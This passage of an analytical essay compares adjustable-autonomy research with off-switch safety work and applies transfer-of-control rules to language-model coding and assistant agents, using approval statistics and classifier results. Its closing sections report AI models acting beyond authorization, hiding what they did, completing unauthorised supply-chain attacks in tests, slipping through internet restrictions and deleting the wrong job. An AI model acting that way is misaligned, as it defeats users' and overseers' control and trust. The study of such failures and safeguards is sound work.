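Mirsky's group neglected the shutdown literature in 2026, just as the Berkeley group arguably neglected adjustable autonomy in 2016. Mirsky's group also had far more room for references and ten more years of papers to choose from.

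Researchers on adjustable autonomy also left out some of their own predecessors. The 2002 article doesn't cite Sheridan's work on supervisory control, though it does cite a 1996 field study of how people interact with "lights-out" automation. Such omissions are common when several fields approach the same subject, so the omission of adjustable autonomy research from safety papers is weak evidence that safety researchers were unusually careless.

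### Different words and a changing name

Scerri and colleagues write about transfers of control, coordination and miscoordination, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write about off switches, self-preservation and corrigible agents. Someone who searched for one set of terms could easily miss papers that use the other.

Fern's reference list fits this explanation. It includes the Electric Elves paper with the phrase "practical POMDPs for personal assistant agents" in its title, which nearly describes what Fern's group was building. It omits the articles with "adjustable autonomy" in the title.

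The name of the older field also kept changing. Barber's group called its approach dynamic adaptive autonomy, and later researchers wrote about sliding autonomy, variable autonomy and competence-aware systems. Mirsky and colleagues present transfer-of-control strategies as part of "shared-autonomy research". By 2016, someone looking for this work would have needed several search terms and would have found only part of it with each.

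Differences in vocabulary probably made the older work harder to find, but they explain little of why the off-switch paper doesn't cite it. The Berkeley researchers found Fern's article, which is about desktop software and has no safety vocabulary. They also share the technical language of expected utility, uncertainty and Markov decision processes with the adjustable autonomy researchers. The field's change of name explains even less, since Schurr and colleagues still used "adjustable autonomy" in a title in 2009, and the off-switch paper doesn't cite the field under any of its later names. Nothing in the papers shows that anyone looked for the older work and failed to find it.

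### Turing, Wiener and the fear of losing control

The off-switch paper begins with a debate about dangerous machines. Turing imagined in his lecture that we could keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask how difficult that would be. They mention the belief that a machine will resist only if somebody programs it to preserve itself, and cite Omohundro's argument against it.

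*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* opens similarly, with a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, about machines whose operation people cannot interfere with. It then gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

One of the better-supported explanations is that people who start from different problems look for different research. The 2002 article began with users who did not answer their messages, and its introduction mentions homes, offices, electronic commerce and space missions. That problem leads to research on interruptions and delays, whereas someone who starts from Turing's worry will look for research on why a machine might resist shutdown. The first six references in the off-switch paper's introduction are all about such resistance or the debate over it.

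That explanation doesn't account for the whole list, though. The three works on incentives come from economics, and none concerns machines that resist shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use them to compare the robot to an employee whose contract can't cover every situation. Since they went outside the safety debate for that comparison, they could also have cited work on a program that asks before it acts.

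### Venues, reviewers and short lists

Most of the main papers on adjustable autonomy appeared at conferences on agents, while *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Reviewers who worked on adjustable autonomy might have pointed out a missing reference. The four reviews that NIPS (2016) published with the paper don't mention adjustable autonomy or any other missing literature on human-agent teams, and one calls the discussion of prior work "very comprehensive". The reviewers ask for experiments with real data, clearer proofs and an earlier motivating example, and one questions whether the terminology of non-cooperative games suits a cooperative problem.

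This is direct evidence that the paper passed review without anyone raising the issue, but weak evidence about the later off-switch game. The reviewers were judging a framework for teaching robots, which has less in common with transfer-of-control strategies than the off-switch game does.

The two fields also shared some venues. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both Scerri's article and Fern's. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence hosted the 1999 symposium on adjustable autonomy, and *Corrigibility* appeared at one of its workshops in 2015. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on mathematical results about planning for several cooperating agents, so the Berkeley group knew at least some of the multi-agent literature.

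Space limits may have mattered more. A conference paper with 13 references leaves out most of the relevant work. If, hypothetically, 40 works were equally relevant, each would have about a one in three chance of being cited, so a short reference list is poor evidence of what a paper's authors had read.

Still, the list includes a 2015 news article and a recorded debate, so it could also have included an older paper on deference if that paper had seemed important. Papers with longer lists have similar gaps. Fern and colleagues cite 52 works but not the 2002 article, and Mirsky and colleagues cite three times as many but not the off-switch game.

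### Assistance models as a substitute

Both Berkeley papers cite Fern's article, perhaps in place of research on adjustable autonomy, and explain how their own approaches differ from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says that Fern's group treats the human as part of the environment, while the new framework treats her as making decisions together with the robot.

Scerri's 2002 model also treats a user's reply as a chance event, so the same contrast would have applied to it. A reader who had already seen the comparison with Fern would have learned little about game theory from a second one.

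Fern's model was also more useful than the 2002 model for the Berkeley group's purpose. Like the robot in the off-switch game, its assistant doesn't know what the user wants but can learn it from her actions, whereas the 2002 model doesn't include this kind of learning.

"Assistance" has since become a standard term in safety research. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses it together with terms about shutdown. The paper defines an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot take turns and the robot has to infer the human's goal from the human's actions. In its running example, the two build a shape out of blocks, and only the human knows which shape she wants. Fern's assistant also took turns with a person whose goal it had to guess.

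This explanation has the most direct support in the papers, since they name the article and discuss it. It explains why they don't cite a second paper about helpful assistants better than it explains why they cite none about handing over control. Fern's model leaves out late replies, interruptions and deadlines, but the Berkeley researchers would have felt the lack of these topics only if they had wanted to study them, and they deliberately kept their game simple.

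### A different problem

The Berkeley researchers may have left out work on adjustable autonomy because they were working on a different problem. Their off-switch paper groups related work under corrigible systems, cooperative agents and employer–employee models. They present the shutdown problem from *Corrigibility* as the most similar to their own game.

Their earlier framework, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resembles the Electric Elves even less. In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person can make two items in total, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot has to infer from her choice how much she values each kind.

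Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that sees this will conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot will conclude that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 points on her own work and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

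This is a problem about teaching, and the 2002 model has nothing like it, since there the user's answer to a question settles the matter. It makes sense that the Berkeley group looked for related work on teaching and inferring goals.

The explanation is less convincing for the off-switch game, which is closer to the older research. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a general conclusion about when a cooperative agent should defer to somebody else's decision, a central question in adjustable autonomy. A difference between two problems is also usually a reason to cite the other work and explain the difference. Scerri and colleagues cited six neighbouring fields, including metareasoning, contingency planning and processor scheduling, and argued that most of them rest on assumptions that don't hold for their own agents.

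None of these explanations comes from the people who left the references out, and the off-switch paper does not mention adjustable autonomy. The explanations based on assistance models and on the different starting point fit the text best, but a reference list can't show whether its authors had never heard of a work, had forgotten it, or thought it irrelevant.

### Omission, reinvention and borrowing

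A missing citation matters if the older result bears on a claim in the newer work. Horvitz's earlier calculation bears on the off-switch paper's general conclusion about deference, and a sentence about LookOut would have pointed readers to that calculation.

To support the stronger charge of reinvention, somebody would have to show that the later researchers reached an already published result without knowing about it. Part of the off-switch game, the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing, was in print by 1999. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present as their key insight that a robot will preserve its off switch only if it is uncertain about its objective and treats the human's actions as evidence about that objective. Neither Horvitz nor Scerri's group had published that claim.

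The formulas may also be similar because Horvitz, Scerri's group and the Berkeley researchers all worked from standard decision theory. Anyone who applies that theory to a machine that can consult a person will probably write a formula that compares acting with asking.

A claim that the later researchers borrowed without credit would need evidence that they had read the older work, such as a draft that mentions it, a distinctive phrase shared with it, or a statement by one of them. The reference to Russell in the 2002 article shows that Scerri's group knew his research, but it isn't evidence that he knew theirs.

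A claim about the whole field needs a different kind of evidence. Mirsky and colleagues give no citation counts for their complaint about language-model researchers, and the complaint isn't specifically about shutdown research. The title of one preprint they cite is a question about whether agentic AI is reinventing the wheel.

A bibliometric study could test the claim of neglect by fixing a list of older works in advance and counting how often safety papers cite them. It would also need a comparison group, because few AI papers of any kind from 2016 cite an article from 2002. If 2% of safety papers cite work on adjustable autonomy, the same rate among other papers on human-robot interaction would suggest that the older work has faded in both fields, while a rate of 20% would suggest that safety researchers have missed work that a related field still cites.

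## Whether these decision rules suit agents built on language models

Mirsky and colleagues want developers of language-model agents to use transfer-of-control rules. In their example, which is close to the Electric Elves' task, a user gives an assistant access to her calendar and e-mail and asks it to organise a busy week around her work, family and personal plans. She may be happy for it to move a routine appointment, but not to cancel an important meeting. If it asks her about every change, it saves her little time.

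The designers of the Electric Elves knew that Friday would face four kinds of decision, but an assistant built on a language model can write any e-mail and try any tool it has access to. Its user tells it what result she wants but usually says much less about what it may do to get there. For example, she may authorise it to gather information while expecting to make the important decisions herself.

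### What the rules would have to cover

Mirsky and colleagues propose using the older rules to govern when an agent acts, requests information, seeks authorization or returns control. The 2002 notation uses one letter, H, for anything that involves asking the user, but these requests leave her with different amounts of work. If the assistant asks which day suits her, it still plans the week. If it seeks permission to move a dental appointment, she can veto that one step. If it returns control, she has to plan the rest of the week herself.

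They add that the rules must account for uncertain tool results, the reversibility of actions, the agent's permissions, and the person's availability. The 2002 model already covers availability through the reply time, and user constraints cover some permissions. Reversibility and uncertain tool results change the value of acting alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant is 90% sure its user would welcome a new time for the dentist. A welcome change is worth 5 points, an unwelcome one loses 20, and asking loses 1. If she is certain to reply, the options are worth

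- 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 for acting alone
- 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 for asking first.

The assistant should therefore ask. But if it can always restore the old appointment at a loss of only 1 point, acting alone is worth 4.5 − 0.1 = 4.4, and it should go ahead. The dentist may have given the old slot to someone else, however, and if the chance of that exceeds about 47%, asking becomes the better choice again. An agent that has never tried to reverse a booking with this dentist has little basis for estimating that chance.

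Mirsky and colleagues also want users to be able to limit an agent's tools, resources and range of tasks without listing every action. They recommend that the surrounding software track who is responsible for what and which commitments are outstanding, so that a failure leads to coordination with the people affected instead of just another call to the language model. No experiment has tested these proposals yet.

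### How current agents hand over control

Most of the evidence about current practice comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. They share control with users in four main ways:

| Method | Who starts it | What happens if the user is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Software around the agent | The agent waits |
| Permission setting | The user, in advance | The setting applies |
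| Clarifying question | The agent | The agent waits |
| Interruption | The user, while the agent works | The agent carries on |

Approval prompts and clarifying questions usually work like H without a time limit, the rule that left colleagues of Friday's users waiting in a meeting room. The wait usually does less harm with language-model agents, because the only person waiting is the one who asked for the work. Interruption has no counterpart in the 2002 model.

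*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with three permission levels. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent can edit files in the user's project freely but needs confirmation for riskier actions. At "autopilot", it needs no confirmation, but the designers have not yet moved any class of action to this level.

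At the default level, the agent must always ask before it writes to other parts of the user's home directory, because it could otherwise change the settings that determine its own permissions. Changing them, deliberately or by accident, would be a small-scale version of a robot disabling its off switch.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed systems, uses a five-level scale based on the user's role. At L1 the user directs the work and makes the decisions, and at L5 the user only observes. This partly answers the objection that levels of autonomy ignore the human partner, but a single product can still span several levels. For instance, people set an agent's triggers and limits by hand on business platforms. In six of the 30 systems, the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, starting work when an e-mail arrives, with no human involved.

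In five of the 30 systems, including two of the five that operate a web browser, users can't easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. This corresponds roughly to level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's older scale, where a person learns what the machine did but can't prevent it. Five systems offer a "watch mode" that lets users oversee critical actions as they happen.

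### How often users approve, interrupt and object

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published much of the available data. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, which its researchers classified using Claude itself. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement with an obvious commercial purpose, gives further figures.

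Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *SWE-chat*, for which they collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, and the figures below are for that agent only. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a prompt and stopping.

| Behaviour | Frequency | Source |
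|---|---|---|
| Full automatic approval | About 20% of new users' sessions, over 40% after 750 sessions | Anthropic, February |
| User interrupts | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Anthropic, February |
| User interrupts | 3.5–5.2% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| Agent asks for clarification | About 3% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| User objects to finished work | After about 46% of prompts | Baumann and colleagues |
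| User approves a permission prompt | 97% of prompts | Anthropic, August |
| User rejects a proposed plan | 39% of plans | Anthropic, August |

Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so part of the difference may come from which users stayed.

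Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies covered different users, and Anthropic may also have counted more kinds of pause. Its list of reasons for Claude Code's pauses includes gathering test results (21%) as well as offering a choice between approaches (35%) and seeking approval before acting (11%).

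Careful users could also produce the 97% approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the proposed commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and each saw one permission prompt containing a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

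Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow each action. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so having them check as well would have added very little.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so developers at work may well be more careful. But a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Respondents who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say that they approved code they did not fully understand.

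### The cost of asking too much

The timing example assumed a single request. The user took five minutes on average to reply, her decision was worth 6 points more than the agent's, and the best time to stop waiting was after six minutes. Now suppose that the agent sends her ten such requests at once and that she divides her attention evenly among them. Each reply rate falls tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02 per minute, so another minute of waiting gains 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 points. The wait cost rises at 0.2*T* points a minute, as before, and the two are equal when

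$$0.2T = 0.12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 0.6$$

The agent should now wait only 36 seconds. Asking is then worth 4.04 points per decision, compared with 4 for deciding alone, so asking about all ten decisions gains about 0.36 points in total. If the agent asks about one decision and makes the other nine itself, it gains 2.51 points, seven times as much.

An agent that plans each request separately will do much worse, because it will wait six minutes for every answer. In that time the user answers only about one request in ten, while the penalty for waiting builds up on all of them. Each decision is worth 1.35 points on average, less than if the agent never asked.

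A real user would probably answer the most urgent requests first. The agent could also put all ten changes into one plan and ask the user to approve it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests they read plans more carefully, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Too many requests also make each answer less valuable. Take the main off-switch example, where an action is equally likely to be worth +20 or −12, and suppose the user approves every good action but stops only a share $c$ of the bad ones. Her decisions are worth

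$$0.5 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 12(1-c) = 4 + 6c$$

At the testers' rate of 13.6%, asking scores 4.8 points, only 0.8 more than acting alone, so the agent should not ask if asking loses more than that. A classifier that allows every good action and stops 89% of the bad ones would score 9.3. The 2002 model can represent this choice, since its agent may transfer a decision to any party, including another program. In practice far fewer than half of an agent's proposals are dangerous, so the scores would be closer together, but their order would stay the same.

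### Can an agent judge its own competence?

These calculations depend on how well the agent would decide by itself, and the agent may estimate this wrongly. Claude Code asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, which suggests that it recognizes some of its limits. Anthropic warns, however, that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Baumann and colleagues find that coding agents rarely signal uncertainty, and that users usually discover errors only when they inspect the work.

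An agent might instead adjust its autonomy as it learns from how people respond to it. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that does this. Its designers argue that developers often can't specify how much oversight they want until they have worked with an agent.

Users who approve proposals without reading them can mislead such an agent, just as they would mislead the invented agent that stops asking after 19 approvals in a row. If users catch only 13.6% of bad proposals, the agent makes about seven bad proposals for each one they reject. The agent will therefore gain autonomy fastest with the users who pay the least attention.

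Users' later behaviour may be a better guide than their approvals. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, only 59% of the code agents produced survived into the versions developers saved. This figure measures whether the work was useful, not whether the agent had permission to do it, and people delete code for many reasons. But it is much less favourable to the agents than a 97% approval rate. Where a mistake would be serious, a fixed limit is still safer than relying on either measure.

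### Decision rules without an explicit model

Language models also generate their next action as text, rather than computing it from the explicit states, probabilities and rewards of a Markov decision process (MDP). The MDP for one office meeting had 2,800 states, and nobody could list all the situations that an assistant with an e-mail account might face. Telling a language model to ask "when the expected utility is higher" doesn't ensure that it calculates the expected utility.

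The best reply is that a separate program can apply the rule. Scerri's group replaced the MDP for auctions with three lines of code once they knew which strategy worked. In the dentist example, the program needs only a few numbers. The language model could estimate the chance that the user would welcome the change, and the program could then compare the options and decide whether to ask.

Mirsky and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour for working out what someone wants. The language model generates possible interpretations, and an explicit record lists the evidence for each and how uncertain it is. These estimates can still be wrong, but people can inspect and correct them, which is hard to do when a decision is made only within generated text.

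Some products already apply simple rules of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action. The agent can read files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because version control keeps earlier versions and lets the user review the changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and returns control to the user. If the agent is running without a user, the software ends the process.

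This is a transfer-of-control strategy with fixed thresholds instead of calculated ones. It shares some of the weakness of Friday's five-minute limit, since the thresholds are the same whether the agent is tidying a test folder or changing a customer database. But the consequences of a poor threshold are milder, because this agent has to stop, whereas Friday made the decision itself when its limit ran out.

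### When an agent exceeds its authority

A rule for when to ask is of little use if the agent ignores the answer. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also had problems with "scope authorization", meaning that it went ahead without asking users for permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

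Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", or giving up at the first obstacle. This is the old problem of asking too much or too little, and a better rule might help. The dishonesty is harder to address because a user can't undo an action she doesn't know about.

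Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra are a bigger problem for the older approach. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs.

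In some runs, the testers had told the model that anything not listed was out of scope, but it continued. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, it failed by disregarding an answer the testers had already given, not by misjudging when to ask. In the 2002 model, that answer would have determined whether the agent went ahead.

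Developers can respond by enforcing limits outside the model. An agent without a password for the customer database can't delete the records there, however it interprets its instructions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 34% of developers' answers about granting more autonomy asked for boundaries such as permissions and approval checkpoints. One developer wrote, "I want to decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy".

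Such limits can have gaps. Mint reported that an OpenAI agent got through a hole in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

Limits on access are also too blunt for many decisions, because the same command can be welcome in one case and harmful in another. Auto mode's classifier tries to tell such cases apart. It is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. Auto mode is designed to block such an action, because the job might belong to someone else.

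The classifier missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. There were only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. An outside check can therefore misjudge the agent's authority much as the agent does.

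Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If the misses are independent, an agent that attempts ten such commands has about a 69% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

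Outside limits can prevent the assistant that plans a user's week from taking some actions, such as deleting her calendar or e-mailing strangers. But the assistant has to be able to write to her colleagues and move appointments, and no limit on its access can block only the cancellations she wouldn't want. Within those limits, it still has to decide when to ask her and how long to wait for an answer.
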